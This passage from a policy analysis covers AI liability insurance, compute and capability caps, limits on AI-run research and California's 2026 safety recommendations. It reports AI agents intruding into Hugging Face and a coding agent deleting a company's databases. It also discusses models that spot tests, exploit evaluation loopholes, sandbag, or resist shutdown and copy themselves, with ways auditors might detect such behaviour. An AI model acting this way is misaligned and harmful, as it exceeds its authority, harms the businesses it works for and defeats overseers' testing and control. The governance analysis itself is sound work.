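The *Financial Times* reported the figure for OpenAI, but its sources disagreed about it, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). Even if the figure is right, OpenAI would have needed nearly seven times as much cover to meet Trout's minimum. The chief executive of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the largest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Trout's $20 billion is therefore an estimate of what the industry might provide under the right arrangements, and nobody can buy that much today.

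The specialist policies also weren't designed for catastrophes. They mostly cover inaccurate output, intellectual property infringement and similar business losses. Cowbell's policy, on sale from January 2027, covers AI systems that exceed their authority, but it is for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents (National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*).

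### Cyber policies after the summer's intrusions

Cyber insurers have mostly responded to the attacks of summer 2026 by clarifying their policies, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE, for example, still pays when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions, especially for events where one model causes losses at many companies. CSIS thinks insurers are responding by excluding more, citing Verisk's drafting of exclusions for AI agents. But Verisk confirmed that work on 10 July, before Hugging Face or OpenAI had disclosed the attack, so it can't have been a response to the news. In early December, exclusions that would have affected a victim like Hugging Face were still uncommon in cyber policies (Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026)).

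A developer whose model attacks someone else is less well insured than the victim. The victim's policy typically covers unauthorised access, whoever or whatever gained it. The developer's own cyber policy may not cover its liability to the victim unless the incident counts as a "system failure", which is hard to argue if the model acted outside the developer's systems. Its professional liability policy generally applies only if the company committed a wrongful act. Compulsory insurance is meant to cover developers' liability to victims, so a law that only required them to hold a standard cyber policy would not be enough.

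Some accidents may not trigger a cyber policy, because insurers usually write these policies with an intruder in mind. In April 2026, a coding agent at a company called PocketOS used valid credentials to delete the company's databases in nine seconds, with no intruder involved. Insurers are beginning to distinguish between AI under meaningful human supervision and AI that acts with little or none, and companies with poor oversight may face higher premiums or reduced cover (Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*).

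### Insurers as private regulators

Even a small policy could be worth requiring if it made developers safer. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can reduce risk by monitoring their customers, and that good insurance terms act as a private certificate of safety. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and American states and cities still adopt its model codes as law. Car insurers have funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety since 1959, and its crash tests have influenced car design for decades.

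Refusing cover can be even more powerful. In 2012, American and European sanctions stopped tankers carrying Iranian oil from getting liability insurance. Major oil ports required that insurance, so the tankers couldn't unload and Iran's exports fell sharply. A developer that needed a policy before training or releasing a model would depend just as much on its insurer.

Some scholars, including Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, think that others overstate how much insurers regulate. The most relevant evidence comes from Schwarcz's later work with Josephine Wolff on cyber insurance. That market had grown for about twenty years and was a commercial success, but it had done little to improve security. Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for few security measures and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed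 ransom payments, which arguably helped to finance further attacks.

CSIS accepts this finding but attributes it to a lack of shared incident data, auditable standards and ways to check what customers did. It proposes a federal incident database and licensed verification organisations, like those in the FRONTIER Act. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standard incident data. This would help insurers regulate, but competition could still push them to accept weak safeguards.

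Insuring frontier developers might work better than cyber insurance because each policy would be much larger. An insurer has little reason to spend $100,000 inspecting a small business that pays a $20,000 premium. With $2 billion at stake, it could spend several million on engineers and still benefit if they reduced the chance of disaster even slightly. American Nuclear Insurers, which inspects reactors, is in a similar position. This advantage disappears if insurers can pass most of a large loss on to the government.

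Insurers' interests also differ from the public's. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that insurers as a group may benefit from keeping long-term risks high, because this increases demand for their products, though it doesn't claim that they do so deliberately. David Sacks suggested that insurers could deny cover to a developer's executives over safety problems reported under a voluntary industry agreement. The threat of losing cover might make executives take known problems more seriously, but it would also give them a reason not to have problems reported.

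### How compulsory cover can change behaviour

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the harm. Parsons's *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance* (2003) divides it into policyholder, claimant, jurisprudential and underwriting hazard. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* applies these categories to AI developers, but uses the term "moral hazard" only for policyholder hazard.

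Policyholder hazard is carelessness by the insured company. A developer might test its models less thoroughly, release them sooner, or choose safeguards that impress an insurer but do little. Whether insurance encourages this, and how much, depends on whether the insurer or the developer pays first. In the earlier example, the developer had $5 billion to lose and $20 billion of insurance. If the insurer pays first, the developer loses nothing in a $10 billion accident and has less reason to prevent it than it would without insurance. If the insurer pays only after the developer has lost its own $5 billion, the policy doesn't reduce the developer's incentive to prevent the accident.

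Few companies would accept a policy that paid only once they were bankrupt, so the memo recommends a compromise. The developer would pay any loss from a model release up to a fixed amount, called the retention, and then perhaps 10 to 20% of the rest. With a $500 million retention and a 10% share, a $5 billion loss would cost the developer $950 million. A developer with few assets would have to set money aside or get a guarantee to cover its part. The percentage share would not apply to the cost of urgent containment in the first two or three days, so that the developer wouldn't hesitate to shut down a dangerous model.

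Claimant hazard arises because people are more likely to sue a defendant that can pay. One study found that after companies had to disclose what they paid to insure their directors and officers, courts dismissed a larger share of securities lawsuits, which suggests that visible insurance had attracted weaker cases. Insurance could also attract weak lawsuits over minor AI accidents. After a catastrophe, however, victims would have good reason to sue anyway, and compulsory insurance is partly meant to ensure that the defendant can pay them.

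Jurisprudential hazard is the possibility that courts and legislatures will extend liability because they know insurers can pay. American courts, for instance, let some people harmed by the drug DES claim from manufacturers in proportion to their market share, because the victims couldn't prove whose pills had harmed them. Courts might do something similar when several models contribute to a disaster. But it is unclear how much insurance influences such decisions. Experiments with mock juries have found at most a weak or inconsistent effect on awards. If courts did extend liability, victims would benefit, but insurers would owe money for risks they hadn't priced.

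Underwriting hazard comes from insurers' own mistakes. If a legal duty to insure took effect quickly, insurers would have to sell standard policies before they understood how developers differ, making them more likely to put safe and risky developers in the same price band. Insurers may also withdraw from the market after a large loss. Since developers would need insurance to train or release models, a withdrawal would stop all of them, including those that had done nothing wrong. A legislature might want that pause after a disaster, but it should decide that in advance.

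Risk-based pricing and inspections can reduce all four problems. Under the memo's proposal, cover would depend on safeguards that an insurer can verify, and minor lapses would lead to higher premiums or lower limits. According to the memo, these measures don't end the shortage of data or rule out many claims at once.

### Where more capacity could come from

Large cover is expensive even if a disaster is unlikely, because somebody must keep the money available. Suppose ten developers need a common fund of $20 billion, and together have a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would use all of it. Expected losses are $200 million a year. If investors want 5% a year for putting their money at risk, that adds $1 billion a year. Each developer would pay $120 million a year, of which only $20 million is for its expected losses.

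Trout recommends an industry mutual, in which the developers would insure each other. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also favours this approach and considers the nuclear industry's mutual critical to that industry's self-regulation. If the ten developers shared a $20 billion loss equally, the nine that had not caused it would together pay $18 billion of it. They would have a strong reason to raise a careless member's premium or expel it, although a member might use the same powers to hold back a rival.

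Members bear the loss up to the fund's limit, and victims bear the rest. The mutual is weakest if members only promise to pay after a disaster, because an AI catastrophe would probably reduce the value of every AI company just when the mutual needed their money. Collecting the money in advance avoids this, but requires the developers to tie up $20 billion of their own capital.

A catastrophe bond brings in money from outside the industry. Investors put up the full amount in advance and receive interest. If a specified disaster occurs, their money pays for the losses, and otherwise they get it back when the bond matures. Because the money is already set aside, a bond is more secure than a promise from other developers to pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that this security makes the bonds expensive.

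Investors have little information about a secret model, so bond prices may reveal less about the danger to regulators and others than some supporters expect. The price would also reflect how much investors disliked the uncertainty. A developer that became more careless after selling a three-year bond might pay no more until it needed a new one. Bondholders also can't inspect laboratories. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore concludes that bonds can't replace standards, underwriting and audits. They could work as an extra layer above an insurer that does this work and bears the first losses.

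The government could instead sell reinsurance for the largest losses. Britain created Pool Re in 1993 after IRA bombings drove private reinsurers out of the terrorism market, and the United States set up a federal backstop for terrorism insurance after the September 2001 attacks. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI but introduce it in stages. It warns that nuclear insurance is a poor template, because a reactor accident happens at one known site, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses. A compute threshold could determine which developers the scheme covers, but officials would still have to decide which losses came from a single AI event.

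Taxpayers bear the risk in such a scheme unless the government charges enough for it. In the earlier example, $20 billion of insurance still left victims and taxpayers with $75 million of expected losses a year. If the government covered the remaining $75 billion for $75 million a year, the developer would face the full expected cost. Halving the risk would then save it $50 million a year, so it would make the $20 million safety improvement it previously rejected.

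The fee rewards safety only if the government notices when a developer becomes safer and lowers its fee, but even private insurers with money at stake struggle to judge this risk. A flat fee would raise the money without rewarding safety, and a fee that was too low would subsidise the project. The memo proposes that the government pay only for narrowly defined events with losses well above private cover, and only for developers that met basic safety requirements. It also proposes basing fees on each developer's loss record, which provides almost no information about catastrophes that have never happened.

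### Harm that nobody could compensate

All these arrangements assume that courts, banks and victims still exist after the disaster. Bloomberg Law acknowledges that insurance would be largely irrelevant if AI caused civilisation-scale harm. Insurers also have no reason to charge for a disaster after which nobody could make a claim. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm and a 0.01% chance of causing human extinction. Its premium would reflect only the $100 billion disaster, so eliminating the risk of extinction would not lower the premium. Bond prices would not reflect that risk either, for the same reason.

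Insurance could still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly, because some safeguards against smaller disasters, such as better security against theft or tests for models that evade control, might also help prevent extinction. But an insurer would have no financial reason to pay for safeguards that helped only against extinction.

A government can charge developers in advance for the risk of human extinction, because a fee doesn't depend on anyone being able to claim later. If it valued the loss at $100 trillion, a very low figure, a 0.01% yearly chance of extinction would justify a fee of $10 billion a year, and a 0.001% chance would justify $1 billion. Nobody can currently tell which probability is closer to the truth, but a $10 billion fee would stop most developers as effectively as a ban.

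## Ceilings on training compute

A developer with enough money could pay even a $10 billion fee and go ahead with a training run. A compute cap would prohibit every run above a stated amount of compute, regardless of the developer's wealth. All the caps described below are proposals, most of them for international treaties.

A reporting threshold that is too low does limited damage, because tests can later clear a harmless model. A training cap has to work without later tests. If it is too low, it blocks useful models, and nobody can show that they are harmless because nobody may train them. If it is too high, a developer may lawfully train a model that the cap is meant to prevent.

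The two Oxford papers on thresholds advise against using compute alone for a decision this final. The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would rather limit capabilities directly, but argues in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that by the time anyone can test a dangerous model, it may be too late to contain it.

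### The main proposals

In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a worldwide cap of 10^24 operations, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty based on the idea. Governments that joined would ban systems above 10^24 and require safeguards, such as security measures and outside audits, for systems above 10^21. They would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that exceeds humans in most or all domains), however little compute these took. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it, and its members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds.

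This treaty bans possession and use as well as development, with no exception for existing models. Read literally, it would have required governments to withdraw GPT-4 and nearly every leading model since.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) gives an example with a much higher training limit of 10^27 operations. It also limits running a finished model to 10^20 operations per second, the full speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. A cap on training alone would leave this inference compute unrestricted. Companies operating in the United States would register runs above 10^25 operations with a federal agency.

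Aguirre's training limit is twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run, so it would limit further growth in scale without affecting any model with a published estimate. The cap of 10^24 FLOP is one five-hundredth of the Grok 4 estimate. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, the largest permitted run would cost about $700 million under Aguirre's limit and $700,000 under the 10^24 cap.

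*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and suggests a conditional treaty. Crossing the treaty's compute threshold would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if they judged the risks unacceptable. The threshold's exact value matters less than it would in a true cap, because the institutes decide case by case.

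The effect of such a treaty depends on who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, ideally by explaining how a system reaches its conclusions. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil acknowledge nobody can do this yet and would accept broader risk assessments. If developers had to prove safety and could not, the conditional treaty would work as a ban starting at its threshold. The institutes might seldom stop anything if they had to prove danger instead, because a model's ability to answer hard biology questions doesn't prove that it can help a beginner make a weapon.

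*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's governance team, is the most detailed proposal. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans new training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. (The paper's commentary says these runs need reports but not approval, so the point may not be settled.) Smaller runs would need no permission. The coalition's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing. People could keep using existing models.

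| Proposal | Ban starts at | Duties on smaller runs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | Safeguards above 10^21 | Member states, later an international agency |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP/s for running | Registration above 10^25 | A regulator, using reports from those who control the hardware |
| Scholefield and colleagues | No fixed ban | Audits above a compute threshold | A network of AI safety institutes |
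| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of old models | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 | American and Chinese inspectors and a joint technical body |

### How MIRI arrived at 10^24 and 10^22

MIRI aims for a cap that leaves the world with the most advanced AI it can have without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. Setting the cap exactly would require knowing how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Nobody knows either figure. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but not which loss corresponds to which dangerous ability. They also assume fixed algorithms and data, but both are improving quickly.

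The danger may also be close. AI companies have said they can't rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI doesn't think frontier models are yet dangerous in the sense it cares about, but it can't say how far above them the danger begins. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the cap should be far below the frontier.

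MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect one to two years after the proposal, while the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. A run of 10^24 operations would by then produce a model as capable as one that took 3 to 9 × 10^24 when MIRI wrote, which still leaves a wide margin. But at Scher's lowest estimate for catch-up progress, sixteenfold a year, the figure would reach about 2.6 × 10^26 after two years. That is half of Grok 4's compute, so most of the margin would be gone before the cap took effect.

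By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had released the weights of many of them. No government can recall those files, so Scher and colleagues would let people keep using the models and limit only their further training, to 10^23 operations. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and post-training made up about a fifth of that, or eight times the limit. A developer therefore couldn't lawfully repeat the post-training that turned DeepSeek's base model into a reasoning model. New models trained within the agreement's limits would probably be weaker than the best existing ones, so the agreement would roughly hold AI at the level it had reached when the agreement was signed.

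The lower threshold of 10^22 operations depends partly on hardware. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Hobbyists wouldn't cross the lower threshold by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless. Inspectors would allow only methods from an approved list above the threshold. Anyone who had secretly invented a better algorithm would have to use it in a smaller run or on hidden chips.

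MIRI calls both numbers gambles. It is betting that 10^24 operations are too few to train a superintelligence with the algorithms available when the agreement is signed, and that 10^22 are too few even with methods developed illegally afterwards. Its reasoning makes a good case for a low cap for anyone who shares its view of the danger, but it would support 10^23 or 10^25 almost as well. MIRI says it isn't tied to the figures.

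Leaving old models in use also assumes they are safe enough to run. That was easier to believe in 2025 than after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments will have to control its use as well as its training.

### Why the cap needs limits on research

Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on training compute would not by itself pause AI development, because algorithms and data would continue to improve. Developers who are not allowed to use more operations will try to use the permitted ones more efficiently.

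Miotti expects governments to lower the cap as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, holding capability constant for five years would mean lowering the cap from 10^24 operations to about 4 × 10^21, which sixteen H100s can perform in three days. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary offices and university departments, and eventually consumer computers.

Scher and colleagues would restrict the research instead. They worry about sudden advances as well as the average rate of progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could come with little warning. An approach to AI other than today's neural networks might also need far less compute from the start.

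The restrictions would cover research on better general training methods, training spread across sites too small to monitor, AI approaches other than machine learning, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which projects to ban and which only to monitor. Member states would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it didn't advance general abilities.

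A ban on publishing AI algorithms would have some precedent. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private person discovers it. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. A ban on publishing AI algorithms would raise the same question and affect many more people.

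The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This might stop a large research programme. The authors concede that a few people with ordinary computers could develop a new approach unnoticed, and such an approach would most damage an agreement based on counting operations.

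### Verification between states that don't trust each other

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Each member state would therefore have 120 days to find every cluster on its territory with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. The state would give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update the register every 90 days. Owners of small clusters could keep ownership of their chips but would have to use them remotely. Governments could trace undeclared chips through sales records, electricity use, satellite images and informers.

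New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed for them. Monitors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and the coalition would stop production wherever they couldn't do this.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. They could measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a declared job to see whether it gave the same result. They could also slow the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much more communication between chips than running a finished model does, so slow connections can prevent large-scale training while leaving chatbots available. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

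A member that suspected a secret site could request an inspection, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council approving the request. But the council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Both would have to rely heavily on their own intelligence services. The agreement would forbid members to interfere with each other's satellites and similar monitoring, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

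Detecting small clusters is the largest unsolved problem. The authors think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be very hard to find. Yet 1,000 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in 12 days, and 100 can do so in four months. A government could therefore break the cap with hardware its rivals might never find. The authors also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably.

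This matters less if the danger begins well above the cap. At the same speed, 1,000 H100s would need sixteen years to perform the 5 × 10^26 operations used to train Grok 4. A cap far below the frontier thus gives inspectors a margin for error, but better algorithms would shrink it every year.

Chips that report their own use could help, but according to research that Scher and colleagues cite, they could take two to five years to make resistant to tampering by governments. Detecting whether a finished AI system is secretly doing forbidden research is harder, because such research uses the same chips in the same way as permitted work.

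If a state broke the rules or refused to join, members would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its AI projects or bomb its data centres, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A state outside the agreement would have made no such promise, and might treat an attack as an act of war. The threat is also more believable against a small country than between the United States and China. The paper acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and suggests starting with joint declarations, hotlines and sharing information about chips.

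### Objections to a cap

Hardware could accumulate during a cap and cause a sudden jump in capability when the cap ended, a problem known as overhang. If the world's AI computing capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, the lower of Kumar and Manning's two estimates, it would be about 450 times as large after a five-year cap. Developers could use it all at once, without first training the intermediate models that might have revealed a danger. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the combined increase would be about 110,000-fold. These figures are probably too high, since companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train large models, but they would still want many chips to run existing models.

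Finke imagines governments raising the limit gradually. If they tripled it each time, they would need six steps to get from 10^24 to the level of Grok 4, and could test new models after each step. Scher and colleagues would also let the coalition limit yearly chip production and would restrict research on more efficient chips. These measures should work if governments end the cap together, but they offer much less protection if the agreement collapses. Finke notes that developers confident that the agreement will expire could spend the remaining time preparing to expand rapidly. A state that withdrew from the MIRI agreement would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, but a government determined to restart training might refuse.

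A state that broke a ceiling on training compute could gain an advantage over those that complied. With 100,000 H100s, a state that expelled the inspectors could repeat a run of Grok 4's size in about two months. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would also lose the use of existing AI. They argue that cheating makes no sense anyway, since a superintelligence would threaten the state that built it. That argument will deter only governments that believe it, and a leader who expects AI to bring an ordinary military advantage has a strong reason to cheat.

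The authors reject a cap in only one country because of the same competition. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

A cap also deprives people of the benefits of larger models, and this loss grows the longer the cap lasts. Scher and colleagues would reduce the loss by keeping old models available and exempting some safe uses. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the remaining loss, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an outcome at least as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The survey records only opinions. A cap is worth only as much as the risk it removes, so one that merely moved the same training to secret sites would be worth nothing. If extinction is valued at $100 trillion, as in the earlier example of a government fee,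 a cap that lowered its probability by one percentage point would be worth $1 trillion.

Several proposals would let a joint international laboratory exceed the ceiling set for other developers. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil would let a multinational consortium develop models above 10^24. A treaty drafted by Tolga Bilge would reserve runs above 10^23 for a joint laboratory and ban all runs above 2.5 × 10^25, including the laboratory's own. Such a laboratory could study how to control powerful AI without racing against competitors.

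But the case for a cap is that nobody knows how to build such systems safely, and that applies to an international laboratory as much as to a company. If the laboratory can safely exceed the cap, governments will ask why their own important projects can't. Bilge's upper limit on the laboratory partly meets this objection. Scher and colleagues' proposal fits better with their reason for having a cap, because it allows no such exemption at the start and lists a monitored global project only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

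### When a cap should end

Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none specified conditions for ending the treaty completely. Their exit clauses mainly cover members that want to leave early. He then graded possible conditions for relaxing a compute cap by four standards: accuracy (whether the condition reflects a fall in risk), verifiability (whether everyone can tell when it has been met), how much freedom it leaves governments, and how well similar conditions have worked before.

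| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety research and social resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No condition for ending | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

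These grades are Finke's own judgements. His low mark for a time limit makes sense, because five years can pass without any progress on safety. An absence of incidents is also weak evidence, since people can learn little about larger models from those kept below the cap. Someone could also deliberately cause an incident to prolong the cap.

Progress on safety is the most relevant condition but also the hardest to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

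Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice of conditions. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out what conditions would make further development safe. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties couldn't agree on them by the deadline, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. Miotti would require six months' notice, and Scher and colleagues would require a year.

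What happens when governments disagree may matter more than the conditions themselves. Finke's plan expires after five years unless governments agree to extend it, so a government that wants to resume large-scale training can wait and then refuse. The MIRI agreement has no end date, and the United States and China could each veto raising the cap, so either could keep the cap in place for as long as both remained members. The MIRI proposal suggests waiting for years of success in making AI systems reliably follow human intentions, which it says could take decades. A government that doubts the danger would find Finke's version easier to sign. But five years is a short time to found an organisation and agree on safety tests that researchers have not yet invented.

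## Limits on capabilities and on AI-run AI research

A compute cap depends on a guess about how many operations it takes to produce a dangerous ability. A capability cap instead forbids developers to train, keep or release a model that has a specified dangerous ability, however few operations its training took. In 2026 researchers and officials also proposed limits on the research that leads to such models, especially when AI systems do much of that research.

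### What a capability cap forbids

Suppose a law forbids models that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. If it bans only release, a developer may still train the model, test it and use it internally. Company safety frameworks with capability thresholds already work roughly like this. If the law also bans keeping the model, the developer has to delete the weights. That removes the danger of theft but destroys a model that may have cost $70 million or more to train. A ban on training goes furthest, because it aims to prevent the model from being created at all.

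A ban on training is also the hardest to obey. A developer can calculate before a run whether it will exceed a compute cap, but no formula predicts whether the finished model will be able to troubleshoot a virology experiment. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities not yet seen in existing ones, so tests of the previous model are an incomplete guide. A developer could therefore break the ban and find out only when the run ended. If the law punished even unknowing violations, careful developers would stay well below the scale at which they expected to break the ban, in effect setting their own compute caps.

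A regulator could decide case by case instead. The California Attorney General's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* describes a proposed ballot initiative under which a commission would review notices of "AI capability expansions" and could delay them in limited circumstances. Fines for some violations could reach 20% of a company's revenue from California. But if the expansion was a new training run, the commission could judge only the developer's forecast.

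### Tests that miss an ability

Even for a finished model, a capability cap needs a pass mark, and test scores vary by chance. Suppose the law lets a model solve at most 20% of a class of dangerous tasks, and the test uses a random 50 of them. A model that would solve 25% of the whole class still has about a one-in-four chance of passing. If its developer makes five slightly different versions and tests each on a fresh draw, the chance that at least one passes is about 78%. A workable cap would have to limit retries or set the pass mark well below the level that worries the regulator.

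Some models also behave differently when tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A cap on capabilities also gives companies a commercial reason to want low scores, and a company might deliberately train its model to underperform on tests.

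AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests two ways to detect abilities that a company has trained its model to hide. Auditors could fine-tune the model on the tested tasks before measuring it, which should bring out a hidden ability. They could also use AI systems to search the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to do badly. The group thinks these checks would probably expose the cheating, but it has tests of AI research ability in mind. Fine-tuning is riskier when testing for other dangers. For example, fine-tuning a model on pathogen design to test that ability may produce a model that the cap forbids.

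A model can also gain abilities after the test without further training, for instance when a customer connects it to a biological design tool. The developer may never learn of this. Regular retesting would catch some of these gains, but only those that come from tools the testers think to try. If the weights are public, a ban on keeping a model with a given ability would make everyone with a copy an offender as soon as somebody found a combination of tools that gave the model that ability.

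### Using only older models for research

AI Futures Project also proposes a narrower limit on what a company may use its models for. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. Under the proposal, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The group considered a limit based on capability scores but thought it more complicated, and the date a model finished training is easier to check than its capabilities.

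The rule would matter most if self-improvement were fast. If a company finished a new generation of models every 18 months, its researchers would have to work with the previous generation for nine of those months. If AI-run research shortened the interval to three months, they would be about three generations behind. People who doubt that self-improvement will be fast can therefore accept the rule and expect little disruption from it.

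AI Futures Project expects two further benefits. The public would probably get each model before the developer's own researchers could use it, the reverse of normal practice, and AI systems capable of sabotaging research would reach those researchers later. However, the rule wouldn't stop a company from training and selling a very capable model, and research by people could continue at full speed.

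### California's recommendations

After attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked two state agencies in September for safety recommendations by 16 November (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it in Washington two days later (L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026)). This is the report that found the 10^26 threshold too narrow.

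The report's most unusual recommendation is to give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. The power would stay on standby until automated research created a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session, a grassroots campaign, quotes the report as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." A standby power is much weaker than a ban, although Charlie Bullock of LawAI welcomed the plan as "BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT" in a comment reproduced in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026).

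The campaign wants a cap now because it fears that by the time the danger is clear it may be too late. Whether officials could use the standby power in time depends partly on how much they know about developers' work. The report also proposes requiring developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development (CalMatters). These figures would show officials how quickly automated research was growing and what a given cap would cut. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, wants licensed auditors to give first priority to examining AI's progress towards self-improvement. It also backs the report's view that large spending on AI research should be enough to bring a company under the heavier rules, whatever its revenue.

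Under the shutdown power, state officials could order a developer to halt a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once. The developer could challenge it in court but would have to obey it during the review unless the court granted a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards. The developer would have primary responsibility for containing its model, and the state would step in only if the developer failed or refused to act.

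The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that developers would have to plan with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and cut off access. Independent testers would regularly check that a model couldn't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The newspaper acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are difficult to disable. A shutdown order would therefore work best on an unreleased model on the developer's own chips, and worst on one whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

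Officials also have to hear about the problem in time. The July attack on Hugging Face was over within five days, but California allows 15 days to report a critical incident. The report would shorten that limit to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent.

None of these recommendations was law as of late November 2026. California can't order an emergency shutdown or cap self-improvement unless the legislature gives it the power. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom had raised the possibility of a special session in September, and both AI Special Session and AVERI called for one after the report appeared. He leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. Becerra did not mention a limit on self-improvement, so that recommendation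 looks the least certain to become law. Meanwhile, in the week of the report's release, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI for allegedly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, the L.A. Times reports.

### Moving compute away from capabilities research

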